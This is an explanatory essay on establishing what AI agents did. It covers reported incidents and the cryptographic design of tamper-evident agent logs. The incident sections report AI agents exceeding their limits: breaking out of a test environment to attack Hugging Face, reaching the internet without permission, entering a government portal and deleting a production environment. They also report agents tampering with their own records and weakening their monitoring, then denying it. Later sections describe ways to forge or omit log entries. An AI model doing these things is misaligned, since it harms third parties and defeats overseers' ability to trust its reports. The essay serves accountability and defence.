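On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's staff hadn't realised that their own models had broken out again until Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its test environment. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. The staff asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, but it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI says in its technical report that Hugging Face had also come across the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server.

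The credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where another intruder could have found them too. The storage account and the server name are much harder to attribute to another intruder. The two companies had also collected their evidence separately, and OpenAI had strong reason to hope it wouldn't match.

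OpenAI's records showed that most of the activity came from a research model the company never intended to release, and that GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI also found that agents from many separate test runs had contributed, whereas Hugging Face had described a single agent.

The records also pointed to a different likely motive. Hugging Face had inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many agents already had the right answer and believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

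One agent wrote in its reasoning that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". This is evidence against the agent because it suggests that the agent hadn't simply misunderstood the limits of its task. Hugging Face's logs probably couldn't have supplied that evidence.

Some of the records incriminated OpenAI. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, after another alert, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. These admissions are fairly believable because they make the company look bad. OpenAI also maintains that the safeguards in its released products would have detected the attack. This claim may be true, but it needs more outside support because it helps sell the products.

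### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine some of this evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

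The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limitations, OpenAI gave them a much fuller set. To check how complete it was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. They also found that some agents had tampered with small parts of their own records, and couldn't rule out other changes they had missed.

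OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the questions and dates in advance. The scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, although METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its editorial decisions.

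The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Hugging Face avoided this problem by using GLM-5.2, but it did so only because the commercial models had refused to help.

### Did the record clear Kiro?

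Amazon has publicly cleared its own coding agent, Kiro. In December 2025, a tool that shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud services failed for 13 hours in one region of mainland China. According to GeekWire's summary of a *Financial Times* report, four unnamed people said that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same mistake, but pointed out that an AI agent had made it.

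Both accounts could be true. The permissions explain how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. The trace might settle the matter by showing what the engineer asked for, what Kiro proposed and whether anyone approved it. If the engineer read the deletion command and approved it, "user error" would be a fair description. If the engineer asked for a small repair and Kiro deleted everything without asking again, Kiro would deserve much of the blame, whatever permissions it had.

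Outsiders couldn't check Amazon's reading of the record against the record itself. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, Amazon produced an internal report on the outage but never shared it publicly. Amazon also has a commercial interest in its reading, since it sells AI agents to its cloud customers.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after four serious failures of Amazon's shopping site in one week. Fortune (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that internal documents had mentioned the company's AI initiatives as a cause, and that somebody had quickly deleted the mention. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that AI hadn't caused it. The *Financial Times* corrected some of its initial claims, and the deleted passage may have been wrong. But readers can't tell whether the deletion fixed an error or hid AI's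 role without seeing the earlier drafts and the evidence behind them.

### Who gains when an agent is cleared?

Nobody can prosecute or sue an AI agent at present, so clearing one mostly moves the blame to somebody else. Suppose a travel agency (the deployer) subscribes to an AI agent made by a software company (the developer). Priya, an employee of the agency (the user), asks the AI agent to cancel some duplicate hotel bookings, and it cancels 30 genuine ones.

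| What the log shows | Who looks responsible | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Priya gave the agent the wrong list | Priya | The software company |
| The agency had switched off the step that asks for confirmation | The agency | The software company and Priya |
| The agent cancelled bookings that Priya had told it to keep | The software company | Priya and the agency |

The agency would probably have to compensate its customers in all three cases, but the log could determine whether the agency can recover the money from the software company and whether Priya keeps her job.

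More than one of these findings can be true. If the agency had switched off the confirmation step and the agent had also ignored Priya's instructions, the software company could truthfully announce that the agency had misconfigured the product, while leaving out the agent's error. If only the company had the full log, Priya would struggle to prove that she had given the right instructions.

Amazon developed Kiro, deployed it, and employed the engineer. It was responsible for the outage whether the tool or the engineer was at fault, but a finding of user error protected the reputation of a product it sells.

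OpenAI had a similar interest in saying which of its models had attacked Hugging Face. Dubach notes that OpenAI said Astra, which it was preparing to release, wasn't involved. OpenAI later added in its technical report that a model from the same family as Astra, with different final training, had broken into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The two statements don't conflict, but a customer deciding whether to trust Astra would want to know about both.

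Criminal liability is a harder question. Schneier asked why the US authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. One reader replied that intent would be difficult to prove and that the case looked more like recklessness. Evidence that the agents chose the target themselves would help OpenAI against a charge of deliberate hacking, but it could hurt the company in a negligence lawsuit by showing that OpenAI had lost control of its test.

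Hugging Face's chief executive firmly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. One of the company's investigators told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That finding makes the agent look less destructive but doesn't excuse the break-in.

An agent's record can also incriminate the user. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 agent sessions that investigators recovered from hackers. The logs included the hackers' instructions, and the investigators found evidence of breaches at at least 14 companies. The logs help Anthropic and OpenAI show that people directed the attacks, but they also raise the question of why Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards didn't stop the attacks.

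Withdrawal from use is the closest thing to a penalty for a model. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped running the research model that had led the attack on Hugging Face, along with models derived from it. This was more a safety precaution than a punishment, but a mistaken record could have led the company to shut down the wrong model and leave the dangerous one running.

### A right to the record

Priya would be in a stronger position if she had her own copy of the log. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) proposes that people should be entitled to a complete, verifiable record of everything an AI agent does on their own computers. Zhang reasons from data protection that if people have a right to see the data others hold about them, they should also have a right to see what an agent did on their behalf.

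Zhang built a program, PunkGo, to keep such a record. The agent has to send its actions through PunkGo, which logs them and can hold risky ones until a person approves. The agent can't edit the log. PunkGo handled about 400 actions a second in tests, so in under a minute it could log as many actions as Hugging Face reconstructed. The approvals may be the most useful part of the record in a dispute like the one over Kiro, because they would show whether the user had agreed to the deletion.

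But Zhang acknowledges that PunkGo doesn't protect the log from somebody with full control of the computer, who could stop the program and rebuild the record. On a personal computer, that is usually the owner. An honest user could therefore learn from the log what the agent had done, but the developer could reasonably ask whether the user had changed it.

The right would also do little for third parties. OpenAI's agents started on OpenAI's computers, so under Zhang's proposal the record would have belonged to OpenAI, not Hugging Face. Dubach's suggestion fits that case better. He wants each party to keep logs that let the others reconstruct what happened, as Hugging Face and OpenAI eventually did.

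### When the company decides what to disclose

Outsiders may not know that an agent has done anything that needs reconstructing. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching healthcare costs entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, 84 days later. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complaining that this had taken "way too long". The Australian government may have been slow too, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that show delays in Canberra.

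OpenAI and the Australian government agreed that there was no evidence of access to patients' records, but they differed on what else the model had done. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that OpenAI described access to overall statistics and internal file names, while Albanese said that the model had also written files to a server. Investigators were still examining this in late September. They could compare OpenAI's trace with the government's server logs, as Hugging Face did with its own logs. But if a server keeps logs for only 60 days, those covering the breach would be deleted before a warning that came after 84 days. The plaintiffs who sued Tesla could recover deleted crash data from the car, but a government has no reason to preserve logs of a breach it doesn't know about.

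OpenAI had also decided not to disclose that its agents had taken over DseWiki, a German-language coding site. Outside researchers documented more than 15,000 edits, going back to mid-May. OpenAI explained that the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared" (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Researchers then traced the agents to at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

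OpenAI has disclosed other cases, including the agent that weakened the monitoring of its own work and then denied doing so. Outsiders could hardly have discovered that case, because the agent left no edits on anyone else's website. Companies have a reason not to publish such cases, because one that does may look worse than a rival that has had more of them but published none. Nobody can criticize a company for staying quiet without knowing that it had something to report.

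In September, OpenAI was preparing a voluntary framework for reporting such incidents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover these events, and that expanding those laws would be a more durable solution.

Even with a legal duty to report, companies couldn't report incidents they hadn't noticed. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* relies mostly on public reports, plus two cases that companies shared anonymously. METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept secret or failed to detect. Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

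## Can tamper-evident logging make a self-kept record trustworthy?

METR's investigators couldn't be sure they had found every change that OpenAI's agents made to their own records. Cryptography can help by making a log tamper-evident, so that a checker can detect later changes, though it doesn't prevent them. The methods are old and take little computation, but they work only if somebody other than the log's keeper holds a small piece of the cryptographic output. They also can't show that the log was originally true or complete.

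### A chain of fingerprints

A cryptographic hash function calculates a short fingerprint from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a fingerprint, or to work back from a fingerprint to an unknown file.

In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each log entry also depends on the fingerprint before it:

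h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)

Here e_i is the entry in position i, h_i is its fingerprint and H is the hash function.

Suppose a shop's AI agent gives three customers refunds of £20, £65 and £30, and logs each one. Real fingerprints are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy hash that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the refund and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from a fixed number, 11. The first fingerprint is 97, because 11 × 7 + 20 = 97. The second is 44, because 97 × 7 + 65 = 744, and the third is 38.

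Somebody later changes the second refund to £15:

| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund of £20 | 97 | 97 |
| 2. Refund of £65, changed to £15 | 44 | 94 |
| 3. Refund of £30 | 38 | 88 |

If the forger changes only the amount, anyone who recalculates the fingerprints will get 94 where the log has 44. Replacing the 44 with 94 moves the mismatch to the third entry. To remove it, the forger has to recompute every later fingerprint, which changes the last one from 38 to 88. An accountant who wrote down 38 at the time will notice the change.

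Without the accountant's note, nobody will notice a rewritten log, because a keeper who holds the whole log can recompute the chain in a moment and the new chain is as consistent as the old one. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes the same weakness in an open-source logging package for agents, where a user could delete one embarrassing day and rebuild the chain. The remedy is an outside witness, a party that holds a copy, fingerprint or matching record of the same events. The witness needs to store only the number of entries and the latest fingerprint, which here are 3 and 38. If the log has grown to 500 entries by the time of a dispute, a checker can use the count to find the third entry and see whether its fingerprint is still 38.

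Unlike a real hash, the toy hash would give refunds of £65 and £165 the same fingerprint, so a forger could swap one for the other without changing the chain.

### Proving the date

We have only the accountant's word for when he wrote his note. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposed a service that could date a document without reading it. A customer sends the document's fingerprint, and the service returns a dated certificate. Because a customer might bribe the service to backdate a certificate, the paper also describes procedures to resist this. One is to link each certificate to those issued just before it, so that a backdated certificate would have to fit into a sequence that other customers already hold parts of.

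Dave Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) set out the principle behind this in a follow-up paper. To prove that a document existed before a certain time, its owner has to use it to cause an event that others can observe, such as the printing of its fingerprint in a newspaper. To prove that it was created after a certain time, the owner has to include something nobody could have predicted, such as that morning's headline.

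Timestamps would have made Hasan Elahi's calendar stronger evidence. If his organiser had sent a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents to an outside timestamping service each evening, the agent in Detroit could have ruled out the possibility that Elahi wrote the 12 September entries months later. The timestamps still wouldn't have shown whether Elahi paid the storage rent that day.

Timestamps would have been less useful for Elahi's photographs. A timestamp of three o'clock shows that a picture existed by three, but he could have taken it the day before. A newspaper in the shot would narrow the range of possible times, though somebody could paste today's front page into yesterday's picture.

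### Destroying old keys

If a computer contacts its witness only once a day, an intruder who takes it over could rewrite everything logged since the last contact, including the evidence of the break-in. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee studied this problem in 1997 and used the term "forward integrity" for protecting entries made before a takeover. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to do this that takes little computation.

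1. The logging computer and a trusted computer elsewhere start with the same secret key.
2. The logging computer uses the key to calculate a code for its first entry. Nobody without the key can calculate the right code.
3. It then hashes the key to get a new one, and permanently erases the old one.
4. It repeats this for every entry.

The intruder finds the three o'clock key but can't compute the two o'clock key from it, because a hash can't be reversed. The trusted computer still has the first key, so it can derive all the others and check every code. If the intruder deletes the two o'clock entries, he can't forge convincing replacements, and the trusted computer will detect that entries are missing.

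Schneier and Kelsey write that no cryptographic method can stop an intruder from deleting log entries. Preventing deletion would take something like a paper printout, and they mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. They add that no method can protect entries written after the intruder takes over the computer, because it will then log whatever the intruder wants.

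The scheme therefore suits an agent that works honestly until someone hijacks it mid-job. It helps much less against a keeper who intends to lie from the start, since he can save a copy of every key instead of erasing it. Frequent contact with a witness limits what he can rewrite. Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that logging computers exchange their latest fingerprints, so that each becomes a witness for the other. Anyone who rewrote one log would then have to explain why it no longer matched the fingerprint held by the other computer.

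### Checking one entry among millions

To confirm that a £65 refund is in the shop's log, a customer has to follow the chain from that entry to the latest fingerprint, which is slow in a log with millions of entries. A hash tree makes this much faster. The log's keeper hashes each entry, then hashes the resulting fingerprints together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one fingerprint, the root, remains. The witness stores the root.

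If the log has eight refunds, the customer with the third one needs only three other fingerprints, one for the fourth refund, one for the first two together and one for the last four together. The customer can combine these with the third refund to recalculate the root, without seeing anyone else's refund. Doubling the log adds only one fingerprint to this proof. Zhang, whose PunkGo program logs agents' actions on personal computers, reports proofs of 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries, or 14 fingerprints of 32 bytes each.

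Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach developed tree structures for tamper-evident logs in 2009. According to Zhang, they showed that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof. A similar proof can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's log unchanged.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined chains, trees and outside timestamps in a system for AI agents. Their program intercepts the agent's tool requests and writes a record of each one, covering:

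- the action the model proposed
- the automatic rules that allowed or blocked it
- who approved it, if anyone did
- the command that actually ran
- the result
- the documents and earlier results the agent was using
- the versions of the software involved
- the other agent that delegated the task, if there was one

The logging design leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some AI companies may forbid customers to log it. The deletion of Jason Lemkin's database was one of the cases that motivated the design. Such a record could show whether anybody had approved the command that deleted it.

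In the main setup, the program groups the records into batches of 100 and builds a tree for each. It combines the tree's root with the previous batch's result and sends the new 32-byte fingerprint to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. It also sends a fingerprint of the previous result, so that a missing batch leaves a visible gap. None of the records' content goes to the blockchain. The operator can encrypt each record's details with a separate key, which makes it possible to show an auditor three actions out of a thousand without exposing the rest.

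Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on a simulated log of 10,000 actions. They edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten places. They also forked the log, producing a second history that matched the original up to a point and then differed. The table shows how often the checks detected each change.

| Protection | Edit | Deletion | Reordering | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
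| Hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain and trees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain, trees and blockchain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The chain alone missed changes to the last entry, because no later fingerprint depends on it. Only the blockchain exposed a fork, since both versions were internally consistent, like the two versions of the refund log. There were no false alarms. These results roughly match what the mathematics predicts, so they mainly confirm that the program works. They don't show how often it would catch a real culprit, who might instead keep an action out of the log.

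The added time and storage are small. Recording an action took a median of 48 millionths of a second, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes of storage instead of 272. Preparing a message for the blockchain took about 30 thousandths of a second and happened once per batch.

Using measurements from a test network, the researchers projected blockchain fees of $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a cheap network connected to Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At the lower rate, the fees for the number of actions Hugging Face reconstructed after the July attack would be about 40 cents.

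The operator can still rewrite anything the program hasn't yet sent. At one action a second, batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of records exposed. Batches of 10 would reduce this to 10 seconds and raise the lower fee to about $23.

The detailed records also made investigation easier. In one simulated attack, an investigator searching a plain log for the safety rule that had checked a harmful action would have found 79 matches, only one of them relevant. The same search in the structured log returned only the relevant match.

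### Logging the approvals

Agent Flight Recorder covers what an agent did, but a dispute may instead be about who put a faulty system into service. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes logging people's decisions, including approvals and waivers of the usual controls, alongside the technical events.

They give the example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. An investigator could use their log to find out which version of the model was answering customers that day, what settings it had and who had approved it. The log wouldn't establish that a particular setting caused the bad advice, because it records only the order of events.

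Ojewale and colleagues built a small prototype that keeps the log in a hash-chained file. The chain alone can't confirm that nobody has altered the log or cut it short, although they write that an auditor can confirm both by replaying it. If the bank deletes the last ten entries, the shorter chain is still valid, and if it removes an embarrassing approval from the middle, it can recompute the hashes that follow. An outside timestamp would fix this, but it is optional in their design and in Sharif's draft format for agent logs.

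### False from the start

A log can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of the coding agent Aider, then made Aider's harness write false records. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the log after the harness wrote it.

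The remedy is to get a record of the same events from something the agent and its harness don't control. Dai and colleagues used two such records. A separate program relayed and copied every message between the harness and the model, and a monitor on the computer recorded which programs ran and which files changed. They then compared both records with the harness's log to find events that were missing from the log and entries that appeared only there, which were inventions or rewrites.

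This caught all 28 false records. In a harder test, with the rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. People with only the log did much worse. In an earlier set, a majority of three readers recognised 37% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals.

The researchers also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to get false entries past them. It succeeded 35 times by reusing genuine sentences from the same log. After a one-line repair, its next 50 attempts all failed.

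Copying the messages isn't enough if the harness also alters what the model receives. In another experiment, the harness changed a failing test result to a passing one before it reached the model or the log. The log matched the copied messages, but both were false. The monitor had recorded the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. This revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. But an exit code can't show whether the rest of a program's output is genuine.

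### Actions that never reach the log

Tamper evidence can't show that a log is complete. An agent that sends four emails but logs only three can have the same log as one that sent three. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that checking signatures, hash chains and a witness's copies of the log can't reveal the omission, because all of these can be the same in both cases.

Omissions can be unintentional. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected some of its model's replies, for instance when the model asked for several tools at once, and then saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified software, and nothing in the logs indicated that anything was missing.

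Sequence numbers can help reveal omissions if the agent can't act without using a number. When a company sees that its bank has paid cheques 101 and 103, it will ask what happened to 102. But if the agent numbers its own entries afterwards, it can omit an action without leaving a gap, so the numbers have to come from the component that carries out the action. PunkGo works roughly like this, and numbers the actions without gaps.

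Even then, an agent could act through a channel that nobody is recording. Agent Flight Recorder doesn't try to rule this out, but suggests that special hardware might one day prove that a known, unmodified program was handling the agent's requests. Blocking the other channels is simpler. In the test with fixed rules, Dai and colleagues let the harness reach the outside world only through their copying program, and no other connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. Those were short coding tasks, though, and OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was supposed to contain them.

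Records kept by the services an agent uses are valuable because, for example, a mail server logs an email however the agent sent it. But the server's log may not show who was responsible. In the four-email case from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a person might have sent the email missing from the agent's log from the same account, so the right verdict is "undecidable" until another record identifies the sender.

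A single email with no recorded approval can disprove a company's claim that a person approves every message, as long as the record of approvals is complete. Confirming the claim takes an independent record of every email and of a person's approval for each. A click on "confirm" in the agent's own chat window doesn't count, because the agent's software recorded it. So incriminating an agent with these records is generally easier than clearing it.

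### Elahi's bank statements

Elahi's bank data could support his photographs, just as a mail server's log can support an agent's own log. The bank data could also cast doubt on the photographs, for example if it showed a card payment in Florida on a day when all his pictures showed California.

A hash chain could have shown visitors that Elahi hadn't changed his copy of the bank data since posting it, but not that the copy matched the bank's original. A digital signature from the bank would have been better. Only the bank can produce this code, but anyone can check it, so visitors could have trusted the statement even though Elahi supplied it and it might clear him.

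A signature wouldn't have solved everything. Elahi could have left out a second account, and cash purchases would have been missing from both records.

### Is it worth the trouble?

Overhead is the weakest objection to tamper-evident logs, at least for the fingerprints. A full second record has more overhead. The one Dai and colleagues kept took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it was used to check, mostly because two harnesses rewrote their whole log file at every step. For the fingerprints to be useful, somebody also has to check the logs against them.

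Software makers may have little reason to add tamper-evident logging. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, told Help Net Security that vendors adopt such logs because it helps them win customers. But he said most halo-record users so far were engineers and researchers trying it out.

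Privacy is a more serious objection. A fingerprint usually reveals nothing about a long document, but a short entry is easy to guess. Someone with the fingerprint of "£65" could hash every amount up to £1,000 until one matched. Software can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the entry before hashing it. The full content still has to be stored somewhere, and a second record is another copy that somebody could steal or subpoena. Ojewale and colleagues also warn against using these logs as an excuse to monitor workers, and they want every inspection of a log to be recorded.

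A permanent record is also hard to reconcile with a right to have data deleted. The operator of Agent Flight Recorder can destroy the encryption keys, which makes the content unreadable but leaves the fingerprints in place. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies European data protection law. A company could also destroy its keys to hide evidence. Unlike an ordinary deletion, this would at least leave fingerprints showing that the company once had records for the hour in question.

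The witness might also go out of business, collude with the log's keeper or be the keeper's own subsidiary. A dishonest log operator can also show one version of the log to a customer and another to a regulator. *NovaFabric* (2026), another system for recording agents' work, guards against this by having several independent witnesses sign each new fingerprint.

With a public blockchain, nobody has to agree on a witness in advance, but a keeper can still run two logs under different names and later produce the more flattering one. A fraudulent tipster can do the same by sealing ten predictions and opening only the one that came true. The remedy is to announce a single official log before anything goes wrong. Agent Flight Recorder has the operator publish its blockchain address, and only the first fingerprint sent from that address for each batch counts.

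The company that supplies the model may be the most convenient witness, because it already receives every message the harness sends. Dai and colleagues retrieved the supplier's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched their own record exactly. A business that uses somebody else's model can't edit those copies, so they are good evidence of what its agent did. They are much weaker evidence when the supplier is also the suspect, as OpenAI was in the July attack.
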